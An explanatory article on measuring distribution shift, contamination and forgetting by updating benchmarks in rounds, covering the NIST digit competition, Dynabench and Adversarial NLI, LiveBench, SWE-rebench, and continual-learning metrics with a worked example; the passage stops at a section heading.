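# Measuring distribution shift and forgetting by updating benchmarks in rounds

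## Why a single test score goes out of date

A benchmark is a set of test items with known answers that researchers use to score machine-learning models. Most benchmarks are static, meaning that researchers test every model on the same items. In a dynamic benchmark, people add or renew items in rounds. A round is one cycle of collecting and checking new items, after which researchers score their models and sometimes retrain them. Rounds cost money and make scores harder to compare, but they can reveal two problems that a single score cannot. The data a model receives in use change over time, and a model can lose old abilities when its makers retrain it.

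Changed data caused problems for researchers long before today's language models. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting competition at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Census workers had written the training digits, and high-school students had written the test digits. Systems with under 1% error on validation data held back from the training source did substantially worse on the official test. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, reports that NIST explained the difference in writers only after the competition, when competitors were already distressed by their results.

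In NIST's report, *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*, Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) scored entries from 26 organisations. About half of the systems read more than 95% of the test digits correctly. A person who classified the first 10,000 of these digits got 1.57% wrong, so they were legible enough. To see how the two sources differed, NIST staff then trained one simple classifier on digits from 450 writers from either source and tested it on both.

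| Classifier trained on | Error on census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers' digits | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students' digits | 3.5% | 3.8% |

Only part of the jump from 1.7% to 6.8% comes from testing the classifier on handwriting from a new group of people. Even a classifier trained on students got 3.8% of the students' digits wrong, so those digits were harder. Very roughly, two of the five extra points come from harder digits and three from training on different writers. These proportions are a guide at best, because NIST had not tuned this classifier much. Some of the difference in difficulty may have come from how NIST prepared the data. It used different programs to cut the characters out of the two sets of forms, and the one for the census forms failed on a much larger fraction of characters. If it failed on the messiest ones, the training set lost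 its hardest examples.

LeCun and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by pooling the two sources and dividing them again. Half of the student writers went into a new training set and half into a new test set, and census digits filled the rest of both. The result, MNIST, became one of the most heavily used benchmarks in machine learning. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) notes that no writer has digits in both sets. Because the new test set matched the training data, it was a sounder way to compare learning methods, but it could not show how well a recogniser would cope with a third group of writers.

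### The random split and what it assumes

Most test sets come from a random split. Researchers shuffle the items they have collected, train on the larger part and test on the rest. The method rests on an assumption called exchangeability: the order of the items carries no information, so that any training item could trade places with any test item. In symbols, for items z₁, …, zₙ and any reordering π,

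P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z_π(1), …, z_π(n)).

If the items a model receives after release also belong to this exchangeable sequence, its average error on the held-out part is an unbiased estimate of its expected error in use, even if the items depend on one another. *Beyond IID* (2026) illustrates this with two analysts of financial transactions. The first has test transactions from the same historical pool as her training data, so a random split works for her even though the transactions are dependent. The second wants to predict future transactions. A random split would overstate the accuracy of any model that exploits information leaked from later dates, so he needs a temporal split, in which every test item is later than every training item.

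A direct way to check whether the two sides of a split are interchangeable is to train a second program to guess which side an item came from. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that such a program scored between 0.508 and 0.515 on the halves of a randomly divided test file, where 0.5 is chance. The paper also reports a score of about 0.86 on a split by date.

Deployment is always a split by date. A language model learns from web pages that somebody collected up to some day, and its users arrive after that day. Thomas and colleagues measured what this costs by training a separate small model on each year of web text, in three large collections, and testing it on the other years. Write L(s, t) for the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of a model trained on year s and tested on year t. They report the excess loss,

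ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

which compares each model with one that trained on the test year itself, so that a year of difficult text does not count against the visitor. The excess was smallest for neighbouring years and grew with the gap. It was also larger for models trained on the past and tested on the future than the other way round, which is unfortunate, since that is the only direction in which anyone can deploy a model. Not all of this is change in what people write. In 2017 Common Crawl, the public web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage, and the number of distinct sites in the collections doubled or tripled.

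Subtracting a fixed amount from every score does not correct for the problem either, because the size of the error varies. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares random and temporal splits for three models that predict clicks, using a ranking measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect order. At one starting date, scores on the random split were about 0.014 higher than on the nearest later day. At another, the difference was under 0.001, and two of the three models scored higher on the later day.

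### Kinds of change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it later processes. One example is a spam filter that was tested on last year's mail and is now used on this year's. Two kinds of shift need separate treatment because they affect an old test differently.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a plant-naming app may be tested on photographs of leaves and then receive photographs of bare branches in winter, but the correct name for each plant is the same. In the NIST digits, crossed sevens, which have a bar through the stem, were far more common among the students than among the census workers, but the correct label was 7 for both groups. Kodak entered two versions of its system that differed only in whether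 crossed sevens had been added to the training set. Adding them reduced the error from 4.7% to 4.1%.

Concept shift is a change in the right answer to the same input, so that P(y | x) changes. For example, the right answer to "What does a stamp cost?" changes when the price does. A less obvious example comes from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers that has revised its subject codes over time. One task that Thomas and colleagues use is to predict a paper's code from its title. To keep the task's original answers, they had to restore three historical codes, including an economics code under quantitative finance that arXiv's current records replace with one under economics. Concept shift makes a test's old answers wrong, whereas covariate shift leaves them correct, though the test items may be less relevant.

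Continual learning means training a model on data that arrive in sequence, with the aim of gaining new abilities while keeping old ones. One project that Thomas and colleagues cite trains a language model on 114 successive releases of Common Crawl. Forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier data after training on later data. For example, forgetting has occurred if a dictation program once handled Texan speakers well but does worse on them after its makers retrain it on Scottish speakers.

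A test is saturated when scores are so close to the top that it no longer separates good models from better ones. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) give the example of GLUE, a set of language tasks that its makers thought was beyond the methods of the day, but which saturated within a year. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) have since studied saturation systematically in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. The best accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has reached 99.87%, but saturating a test does not mean the task is solved. When Wagstaff strung such digits together into ZIP codes, each in one person's handwriting, a network that misread 0.83% of single digits got 2.99% of the codes wrong.

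Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident when developers collect text from the web, where many benchmarks are freely available. Researchers have also done it on purpose to have a known case to study. The randomly divided file in *Excess Separability* comes from an experiment that put half of a test's items into a model's training data and left out the rest. Contamination can make a score too high from the first day, and it tends to inflate scores on old tests more than on new ones because old tests have had longer to spread.

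### A fixed model on new data, a retrained model on old data

Suppose a model scores 80% on a first round of items and 70% on a second round collected a year later. The model hasn't changed, so if the ten-point drop is more than sampling noise, it must come from the data. Users may now ask about different things, which is distribution shift. The people who wrote the second round may have written harder items. Or the first round may have leaked into the training data and inflated the 80%. We can't tell which from the two scores alone, and the NIST case shows that shift and a change in difficulty can easily occur together.

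Now the makers retrain the model on the second round. The new version scores 79% on that round but 72% on the first, where the old version scored 80%. This time the items are the same and the model is different, so the eight-point drop suggests forgetting. But if some right answers have changed in the meantime, a model can also lose points by being up to date. If it has learned the new price of a stamp, for example, it will be marked wrong on the old item.

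*Drift Happens* (2026) measures forgetting separately from the decay in performance on later data. It divides the data into periods and sets aside 30% of each for testing. For the periods a model has trained on, it is tested only on the set-aside items, because it could answer its training items from memory. Those scores show what it has retained. The model is also tested on all the data from later periods, none of which it has trained on, to measure how fast its performance decays.

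Scores on new data do not always fall. Thomas and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on items grouped by year. The models did better on later years when answering questions about news articles, but worse when predicting which papers a scientific text cites.

New test items from a benchmark's original source are a useful control for distribution shift. The original MNIST test set had 60,000 digits, but researchers used only 10,000 of them for decades, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the lost digits in *Cold Case* (2019), partly to find out how much 25 years of reuse had made the official test less reliable. Both sets come from the same two groups of writers, so a clearly lower score on the lost digits would not be due to distribution shift. It would more likely mean that researchers had gradually fitted their methods to the 10,000 digits everyone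 used.

### The Dynabench argument for testing on all rounds

The Dynabench paper gave the worry about forgetting across rounds its present form. It introduced a web platform where annotators write items that a current model gets wrong and other people get right. One objection the paper considers is "What if annotators 'overfit' on models?" If annotators all target one weakness, the next round will be full of items about it, and a model retrained to fix it may lose what earlier rounds had taught it. Annotators would then find the old weakness again, and the model would improve on it but lose something else. Researchers could report progress every round while the model cycled through the same weaknesses. A researcher who scored each model only on the latest round would miss these losses.

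Kiela and colleagues recommend scoring models on all rounds, along with any good static test that exists, and possibly giving older rounds less weight. They accept that it is natural to treat the last round as the best test, but they don't think it should be the only one. They compare this with software testing, where it would be foolish to throw away old tests after writing new ones. Programmers keep old tests because a change in one part of a program can break another part that used to work. Retraining can similarly make a model fail at tasks it used to handle.

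When the intended behaviour of a program changes, programmers correct the tests that no longer fit it. Old benchmark rounds need the same care. After concept shift, someone has to check the reference answers, or the benchmark will mark correct answers as wrong.

The paper's suggestion about weights is harder to apply than it looks, and the paper gives no formula. If a model scores 90%, 70% and 50% on three successive rounds, its plain average is 70%. If each round counts half as much as the one after it, the average is about 61%, which is arguably a better guide to how the model will do next month. But if retraining then cuts the first score from 90% to 60% and leaves the others unchanged, the plain average drops by ten points and the weighted average by only about four. Discounting old rounds makes sense for measuring how well a model handles current data, but it hides the loss that the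 old rounds were kept to detect. The separate scores therefore need to be reported alongside any average.

In 2021 all this was still only an argument. Hate-speech detection, the one task in the paper with four completed rounds of retraining, showed no such cycle. The later models had the highest accuracy on every round, including the early ones. But each of those models had trained on the original data plus everything from the rounds before it, so forgetting was unlikely. The paper also predicts that annotators would eventually find and fix any bias in a model, as long as earlier rounds still counted. It offers no evidence for this, and the prediction assumes that people keep testing for a model's old weaknesses.

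## How a new round of test data is collected

The source of the items in a new round limits what a change in score can mean. Researchers commonly repeat the procedure behind the original test, ask people to write items that a current model gets wrong, gather material published after a certain date, or sample what people ask a model in everyday use.

### Repeating the original protocol

In this design, researchers return to the same kind of source, hire the same kind of annotators, give them the same instructions and filter the results by the same rules. Then they score the old models on the new items. ImageNetV2 did this for ImageNet, a well-known test of labelled photographs. Kiela and colleagues mention that the organisers of the WMT competitions in machine translation and the SemEval tasks on the meaning of text have released new test sets for years. Researchers in those fields already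 accept that they can't compare a translation score from WMT 2014 directly with one from WMT 2016.

If both rounds use the same collection procedure, a fixed model's score should fall by more than sampling noise only if the source material has changed, or if contamination or years of reuse inflated the old score.

Collecting a new round of test data costs roughly as much as collecting the original test. Kiela and colleagues obtained figures from the makers of SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections of sentence pairs written by crowd workers. Writing and checking each item cost about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI.

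The most common fault in a new round is that the procedure differs slightly, because published instructions leave out many small decisions. Suppose one team keeps an item when three of five annotators agree on the answer, and a later team requires four of five. The later team will throw out more ambiguous items and end up with an easier test, even if its writers worked from the same instructions. NIST's use of two character-cutting programs was a difference of this kind.

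### Adversarial collection: the three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Dynabench uses adversarial collection, in which people write items to fool a particular model, called the target model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of this in *Adversarial NLI* and published the result as a benchmark, usually called ANLI.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given a short passage, the premise, and a sentence, the hypothesis. It must classify the hypothesis as definitely correct given the premise (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

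The researchers hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker received a premise and one of the three labels, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the target model would label differently. After each attempt, the worker saw the model's probabilities for the three labels. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, the worker wrote down a likely reason for the mistake.

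Other people then checked every item that had fooled the model, because the easiest way to fool it would otherwise be to write a bad item. Two checkers judged each pair of premise and hypothesis, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. The researchers discarded the pair if the checkers still disagreed with the writer, although checkers could also overrule the writer's label. For example, one premise from round 2 explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The writer's hypothesis was that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. This contradicts the premise, but the model labeled it entailment. One checker chose contradiction and another chose neutral, so a third broke the tie by choosing contradiction.

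At the end of each round, Nie and colleagues built a test set only from confirmed errors by the target model. Some of these items came from workers who contributed nothing to the training set, to show whether a model had merely learned particular writers' habits. The training set also included items that the target model got right, which nobody checked. The researchers then trained a new target model on the enlarged data and started the next round.

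The target language models were versions of Google's BERT and its stronger successor, Facebook's RoBERTa. In rounds 2 and 3, the researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points, and the system picked one at random for each attempt.

| Round | Target model | Target's training data | Source of premises | Confirmed errors, as a share of all items | Average time per confirmed error |
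|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 18.33% | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa copies | The same, plus round 1 and FEVER (claims paired with evidence) | Wikipedia | 8.07% | 355 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa copies | The same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to articles and others | 8.60% | 284 seconds |

Workers found it harder to fool the target model after round 1. The error rate rose slightly from round 2 to round 3, but round 3 also added new kinds of text, so the rise does not mean that the model got worse. On Wikipedia premises alone, the confirmed error rate fell to 6.92%. These error rates can track progress only if the writers and their material stay about the same.

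The test scores follow a different pattern. The table below gives the percentage accuracy on each round's test set, where guessing would score about 33%. XLNet, another language model of the same period, was never a target.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, as target of round 1 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, as target of round 2 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, as target of round 3 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
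| BERT, trained on all three rounds | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet, trained on all three rounds | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

BERT scores zero on the round 1 test because the test consists of items that BERT got wrong. RoBERTa scores above zero in the later rounds only because an item that one copy got wrong was not always one that the others got wrong. The round 2 target's score drops from 68.7% to 19.3% between the first two rounds because the workers selected its failures, not because English changed or the model lost any ability. For a model that was not a target, a low score means that it shares many of the target's weaknesses.

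The content of the items also changes from round to round as writers look for new weaknesses. The researchers annotated 500 items per round by the type of reasoning involved. Numbers and quantities featured in 38% of items in round 1, 32% in round 2, and 10% in round 3 (10% is the figure in the paper's table, but it is 17% in its text). Items that depended on synonyms and other word meanings rose from 13% to 27% over the three rounds.

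A common fault of adversarial data is that a model can answer correctly for the wrong reason. People phrase contradictions differently from entailments, for instance with more negation, and a model can learn these differences without doing any inference. Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on only the hypotheses, and it scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the version that also saw the premises. The researchers conclude that the items were too hard for models of the time. They ruled out useless training data as the cause of the low scores, since RoBERTa scored about 86% on MultiNLI after training on ANLI alone. Still, most of what RoBERTa scored above chance on these two rounds could have come from phrasing.

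Models have improved since then. In 2021, Kiela and colleagues described GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, as barely above chance on ANLI when given only a few examples. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models from the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families on round 3. Without examples in the prompt, the models scored between 45.5 and 61.5 on macro-F1, a measure that weights the three labels equally and on which guessing would score about 33. With examples, each model's best result was between 50.4 and 66.8. Round 3, which was written against RoBERTa, is therefore still far from saturated for open models of this size. The results with examples are slightly inflated because they are the best of several settings, and contamination may also have raised scores, since ANLI has been public for years. The largest of the six models has about 30 billion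 parameters, and the strongest commercial models of 2026 would probably do better.

### Dynabench's error rates and costs

Dynabench's first four tasks were NLI, for which it took over the three ANLI rounds and began a fourth, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. Kiela and colleagues summarise each task by its validated model error rate, or vMER:

vMER = (model errors that other people confirmed) / (all examples collected).

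If annotators write 1,000 examples, the model gets 400 wrong, and checkers confirm 350 of those errors, the validated model error rate (vMER) is 35%. The paper gives these figures for 2021.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | vMER | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% | Wrong label out of three |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% | Too little word overlap with the annotator's answer |
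| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% | Wrong label out of three |
| Hate-speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% | Wrong label out of two |

These figures don't show that hate speech was the hardest of the four tasks. Kiela and colleagues warn that the tasks have different interfaces and different target models. The annotators also differed. Analysts whom the researchers trained and supported throughout attacked the hate-speech model, whereas anonymous crowd workers wrote the ANLI items. Random guessing is wrong about half the time with two labels and two-thirds of the time with three, while in question answering the error rate depends on how much overlap the researchers require. Each figure also pools several rounds with different target models, so none is the error rate of a particular system.

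The 33.24% error rate that Dynabench reports for NLI is hard to reconcile with ANLI's results. ANLI contains 169,265 items, nearly all of the 170,294 that Dynabench counts, and Nie and colleagues report a confirmed error rate of 9.52%. Even if every one of the thousand or so extra examples had fooled the model, the combined rate would be only about 10%. The Dynabench paper doesn't explain the difference, although it mentions elsewhere that the rate in ANLI's later rounds was below one in ten. The two papers must be counting something differently. Until someone explains how, the round-by-round ANLI figures are safer to use than the 33.24%.

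Kiela and colleagues estimate that each ANLI example cost close to $1.00 to write and check, about twice as much as an SNLI example. They expect the price to rise as models improve, because more attempts to fool the models will fail. They argue that adversarial tests may last longer, which could make the extra money well spent. They don't say whether the dollar is an average over all the examples or only those that fooled the model. If it covers all of them, each confirmed error costs roughly ten dollars, because only about one example in ten or eleven is a confirmed error, and only confirmed errors can go into the test set.

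### Fairness to the target model

If people write items specifically to defeat RoBERTa, it will do badly on them for reasons that have little to do with how good it is compared with other models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) looked for this effect in ANLI by training a range of models on SNLI and MultiNLI and scoring them on each round. On rounds 2 and 3, most models performed at chance, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, did better. RoBERTa-large scored markedly below chance, although it was one of the stronger models on ordinary NLI data. No worker had tried to fool this freshly trained RoBERTa, which shared only its pretraining (the first stage of learning, from general text) with the models that workers had targeted.

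The scores of Nie and colleagues support the same conclusion if one compares models with identical training data. RoBERTa beat BERT by 5 points on ordinary MultiNLI items and by more than 16 points on round 1, where BERT was the target. On rounds 2 and 3, where RoBERTa was the target, its lead shrank to less than one point. That drop is much too large to be chance, even with only 1,000 to 1,200 test items per round. XLNet beat BERT by 3.6 points on MultiNLI, 2.4 on round 2 and 4.8 on round 3, which suggests that the later rounds were not so hard that they narrowed the gaps between all models. This evidence from XLNet is suggestive at best, because differences of about two points could be chance with so few items.

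Kiela and colleagues accept that the data may depend too heavily on the target model. They propose using an ensemble of target models instead, with many different architectures and several random starting points for each. They also argue that ANLI's results do not differ dramatically between models, so the problem may not be big yet.

ANLI has already tested the weaker half of this remedy. Rounds 2 and 3 used several copies of RoBERTa trained with different random seeds, and RoBERTa still scored below chance. Nie and colleagues conclude that the workers had found weaknesses of the whole class of models. Extra copies protect against the quirks of a single copy, but they all share the same pretraining and any weaknesses that came with it.

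Mixing architectures should work better. If the system picks one of two unrelated models for each attempt, each model is the target of only about half the items. This divides the disadvantage between the two models, but a model outside the ensemble still gets an easier test than either of them. Dynabench's fourth NLI round pairs two architectures this way, but the paper gives no fairness results for it.

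Only two of the models that Phang and colleagues studied had served as ANLI targets, so they also tested adversarial filtering, a cheaper method related to adversarial collection that requires no newly written items. A program trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the data, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this until few easy items are left. This let the researchers use each of 18 models as the adversary on the same four datasets. When they filtered a test with a given model, that model nearly always fell in the rankings, usually by several places, and it never rose. Human annotators also agreed less on the remaining items. The paper suggests that filtering with an ensemble of models might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but it would not fix the lower agreement among annotators, which appeared with every adversary.

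The paper is cautious about how far this carries over to items that people write, and notes that two target models can't support strong conclusions. It recommends testing a wide range of models and not judging an adversarial test's difficulty by the target's own score. The objection also matters less as a test ages. None of the six models that Perez and colleagues tested was an ANLI target, so round 3 was not written against any of them. But it still concentrates on what was hard for RoBERTa, which may not be hard for a newer model.

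### Items published after a given date

A test can also draw on material that did not exist when a model was trained. Its makers choose a source that keeps producing new material, such as competitions or bug reports, and turn what appears after a given date into items with checkable answers. They retire old items as they add new ones. If a model does well on items from before its training cutoff and badly on later ones, contamination is the likely cause, though the gap could also arise because the later items are harder. LiveCodeBench makes this comparison for programming problems.

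*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) builds questions from recent mathematics competitions, scientific abstracts, news articles and public datasets. A program can check every answer. One task puts common misspellings into a new arXiv abstract, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. The original abstract is the answer key, so a new batch takes very little work to make.

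The maintainers planned to replace a sixth of the roughly 1,000 questions each month, so that the whole test would be new after about six months. The pace was a little slower at first, as the first update only added questions and the second replaced 132. The maintainers hold back new questions for a month before publishing them. To limit the expense, they keep no more than 50 models on the leaderboard, usually with only about two versions from each family.

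The maintainers choose tasks to replace by looking for the oldest ones and those that are easiest for current models. Removing easy tasks keeps the test from saturating, but it can lower scores by itself. Suppose a model scores 60% overall and 80% on the sixth of the questions that the maintainers remove. If it scores 50% on their replacements, its overall score drops by five points, even though the model is the same and the world may not have changed. However, about five-sixths of the questions carry over from one monthly update to the next, and a fixed model's score on those should stay the same apart from random variation.

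Some LiveBench tasks don't depend on recent events. For example, a program generates some of the logic puzzles. New puzzles make it harder for a model to answer from memory, but they contain no information about how the world has changed.

LiveBench was still in use in 2026. *Position* (2026) describes the same replacement rule and analyses the scores of 58 models on 21 datasets in seven categories, up from 18 tasks in six categories in the original LiveBench paper. Some newer projects, such as LiveMathematicianBench, work on a similar schedule. It takes multiple-choice questions from new mathematics papers every month and reports accuracy for each month separately, which is more useful for studying change than a single running average.

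#### SWE-rebench

Software repair suits this design because programmers publish new problems and solutions every day. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a user reports a bug as an "issue" and a programmer submits the fix as a "pull request". *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) turns these pairs into test items automatically. An AI system receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code.

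The researchers began with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved a single issue in a Python project, changed both the code and its tests, and met a few other conditions. This left about 153,400 candidates. A language model then read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing the software. Finally, a program ran the tests before and after the human fix. At least one test had to fail before the fix, every failing test had to pass after it, and tests that already passed had to keep passing. About one in seven candidates passed these checks, leaving 21,336 tasks.

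No person checks each of these tasks, so faulty ones can get through. Typically, the issue is too vague to solve, or a test rejects a correct repair because it expects a particular function name. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict such faults from human judgements. Its predictions matched the human labels 67% of the time on whether the tests were sound and 79% of the time on whether the issue was clear. For clarity, giving every issue the more common label would have done just as well. Automatic installation worked for at least one task in only 31% of the projects, so software that is hard to install is probably rarer in the test than in real life.

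The leaderboard lets readers choose a window of dates and marks a model's result in red if the window contains tasks older than the model's release. The February 2026 round had 57 problems from 46 projects, according to SWE-rebench (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, at a cost of $1.12 per problem. The site lists an error of ±0.66 points for this score, but that can only reflect variation between repeated runs on the same problems. Using a sample of only 57 problems adds an error of about six points. Seventeen other entries were within seven points of the leader, so their order means little.

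The team has since responded to this problem by moving from small monthly rounds to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports this change and says that the next update covered March, April and part of May, with 110 new tasks. At the same success rate, 110 tasks reduce the error from about six points to four and a half. By late June, *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) listed 860 tasks, with the monthly groups still available separately.

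SWE-rebench retires models as well as problems, which limits its use for measuring distribution shift. On the February leaderboard, 63 of the 97 entries have no score because nobody had run those systems on the new problems. Running old models costs money and interests few customers, but without their scores there is no fixed model to compare across rounds.

The team also changed its method in February. It removed worked examples from the prompt, dropped a limit of 80 steps per problem and, for some tasks, began to supply the function names that the tests expect. These corrections were sensible, but the team made them at the same time as it introduced new problems. Kimi K2.5, an open model, rose from 37.9% in January to 58.5% in February, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 57.6% in December to 52.5%. Nobody can tell from these scores how much of each change came from the problems and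 how much from the method. Running a few models on the January problems with the February method would have helped to separate the two effects.

### Sampling real use

The most direct way to measure how well a model serves its users is to test it on their requests. A developer draws a random sample of requests from a fixed period, removes personal details, and has people or programs judge the model's answers. For each new round, the developer draws a new sample in the same way. Test questions can also come from search engine queries, as in the Natural Questions benchmark, which uses Google searches.

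The other three designs only approximate these data. Kiela and colleagues concede that crowd workers are not representative of the general population and that writing items for pay is an artificial situation. A random sample of real requests contains each kind of request about as often as users make it, so the average score estimates how well the model serves them. If the score falls, users are probably getting worse answers, but the reason may be harmless. For example, they may have learned that the model can handle easy requests and started to bring it harder ones.

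Most of the cost goes into judging the answers, because real requests come without an answer key. Judging an answer about a tax return takes someone who knows tax law, and many requests have no single right answer. White and colleagues built LiveBench partly to avoid these difficulties. They point out that people's prompts may be badly worded or cluster around a few favourite topics, and that formatting and tone can sway people's ratings. Language models are cheaper judges, but they tend to give higher ratings to longer answers and to their own.

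Dynabench's sentiment task used a compromise between real and adversarial data. Some workers edited a sentence from a real product or service review until it fooled the model, while others wrote sentences from scratch. The edited sentences had more varied language, but they still can't be used to measure how often the model fails on ordinary reviews, because the workers were trying to make it fail.

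## Measuring forgetting across rounds

After several rounds, researchers have several test sets and, if they retrained the model each time, several versions of it. They can score every version on every test set to separate changes in the items from changes in the model.

### The score matrix

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed keeping these scores in a matrix with one row per model version and one column per round. The paper uses tasks instead of rounds, but the arithmetic is the same. R(i, j) is the round j score of the model version trained after round i.

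In this invented example, a company collects four rounds of questions and retrains its model after each one, producing versions M1 to M4. It sets aside some questions from each round for testing and never trains on them. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 80 | 55 | 45 | 40 |
| M2 | 82 | 72 | 52 | 46 |
| M3 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
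| M4 | 74 | 63 | 68 | 71 |

Each row shows one version of the model tested on every round, and each column shows the scores of all versions on the same round's questions. The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds each version's score on the round it has just trained on. Scores to the left of the diagonal are for older rounds, so forgetting appears there. Scores to the right are for rounds that did not exist when the company trained that version. To fill them in, the company has to keep its old versions and run them again, which is rare for leaderboards.

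M4 scores eight points lower than M2 on round 1 and nine points lower on round 2. The company would miss this drop if it scored each new version only on the newest round. It would then see only the diagonal scores of 80, 72, 70 and 71, where M4 looks slightly better than M3.

### Average accuracy, backward transfer and forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define three summaries of the matrix. For T rounds, average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

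ACC = (1/T) × Σ R(T, j), summed over j = 1, …, T.

For M4 this average is (74 + 63 + 68 + 71) / 4 = 69.0. It is 55.0 for M1, 63.0 for M2 and 65.3 for M3. The average rises with every version, even though M4 has become worse on old questions, because the gains on new rounds are larger than the losses.

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) averages a version's scores over only the rounds it has already trained on. This average falls from 80.0 for M1 to 77.0, 70.3 and 69.0 for the next three versions. It doesn't isolate forgetting either, because it drops from 80.0 to 77.0 when round 2 is added, even though M2 does better than M1 on round 1.

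Backward transfer compares the final version's score on each old round with the score right after training on that round:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], summed over j = 1, …, T − 1.

In the example, the changes are 74 − 80 = −6, 63 − 72 = −9 and 68 − 70 = −2, so backward transfer is −17/3, or about −5.7. Backward transfer is negative when later training has hurt performance on old rounds and positive when it has helped.

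Forward transfer measures how well each version does on the next round before training on it:

FWT = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)], summed over j = 2, …, T.

Here b(j) is the score on round j of a network with random weights. The example doesn't include such a network, so we can calculate only the mean score before subtracting the baseline. M1 scores 55 on round 2, M2 scores 52 on round 3 and M3 scores 50 on round 4, for a mean of 52.3. If the questions have four options, guessing gives about 25%, and forward transfer is about 27 points. With two options, guessing gives about 50%, and forward transfer is only about two points. A language model has learned a great deal from general text before the first round, so its own score before any of this retraining would be a more useful baseline.

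### Forgetting measured from the best earlier score

Chaudhry and colleagues object that backward transfer ignores what happens between the first and last scores. They measure forgetting on round j from the best score that any earlier version achieved:

F(j) = max over i < T of R(i, j), minus R(T, j).

M4's forgetting is 82 − 74 = 8 points on round 1, 72 − 63 = 9 on round 2 and 70 − 68 = 2 on round 3, for a mean of 6.3. Backward transfer gave a mean loss of 5.7 because it compares M4's round 1 score with M1's 80, whereas the forgetting measure compares it with M2's 82. Training on round 2 had added those two points, and M4 lost them too. Averaged over the three old rounds, they account for the 0.7-point difference between the two measures.

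The two measures are easy to confuse because researchers use "forgetting" inconsistently. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) credits its forgetting measure to Chaudhry and colleagues but subtracts from the diagonal instead of the maximum. Its formula would give 5.7 for M4.

Using the maximum tends to overstate forgetting when test sets are small. With 1,000 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so M2's two-point gain on round 1 could be due to chance. The highest of several noisy scores is also likely to be too high by chance. Mean forgetting therefore tends to be above zero even if the model has lost nothing, and the bias grows as researchers add versions.

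Neither measure is enough to judge a model. If the company had kept M1 and never retrained it, backward transfer and forgetting would both be zero, but average accuracy would be 55.0. Chaudhry and colleagues call the failure to learn new material intransigence. To measure it, they train a reference model on all the data so far, then subtract the score on the diagonal from the reference model's score on the newest round. If the reference model scored 75 on round 4, M4's intransigence would be four points. A method that protects old knowledge by limiting changes to the model usually reduces forgetting and increases intransigence.

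A recency-weighted average is one way to apply the discount for older rounds that Kiela and colleagues suggested. Each round's weight is g raised to the power of its age in rounds, where g is between 0 and 1:

WACC = Σ g^(T − j) × R(T, j) / Σ g^(T − j), with both sums over j = 1, …, T.

With g = ½, the weights are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, and M4 scores 69.3, almost the same as its plain average of 69.0. But the weighted average again understates the forgetting. Compared with a version of M4 that matched the best earlier score on every old round, M4 scores 4.8 points lower in the plain average and only 2.3 points lower in the weighted one.

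### Four rounds of hate-speech data

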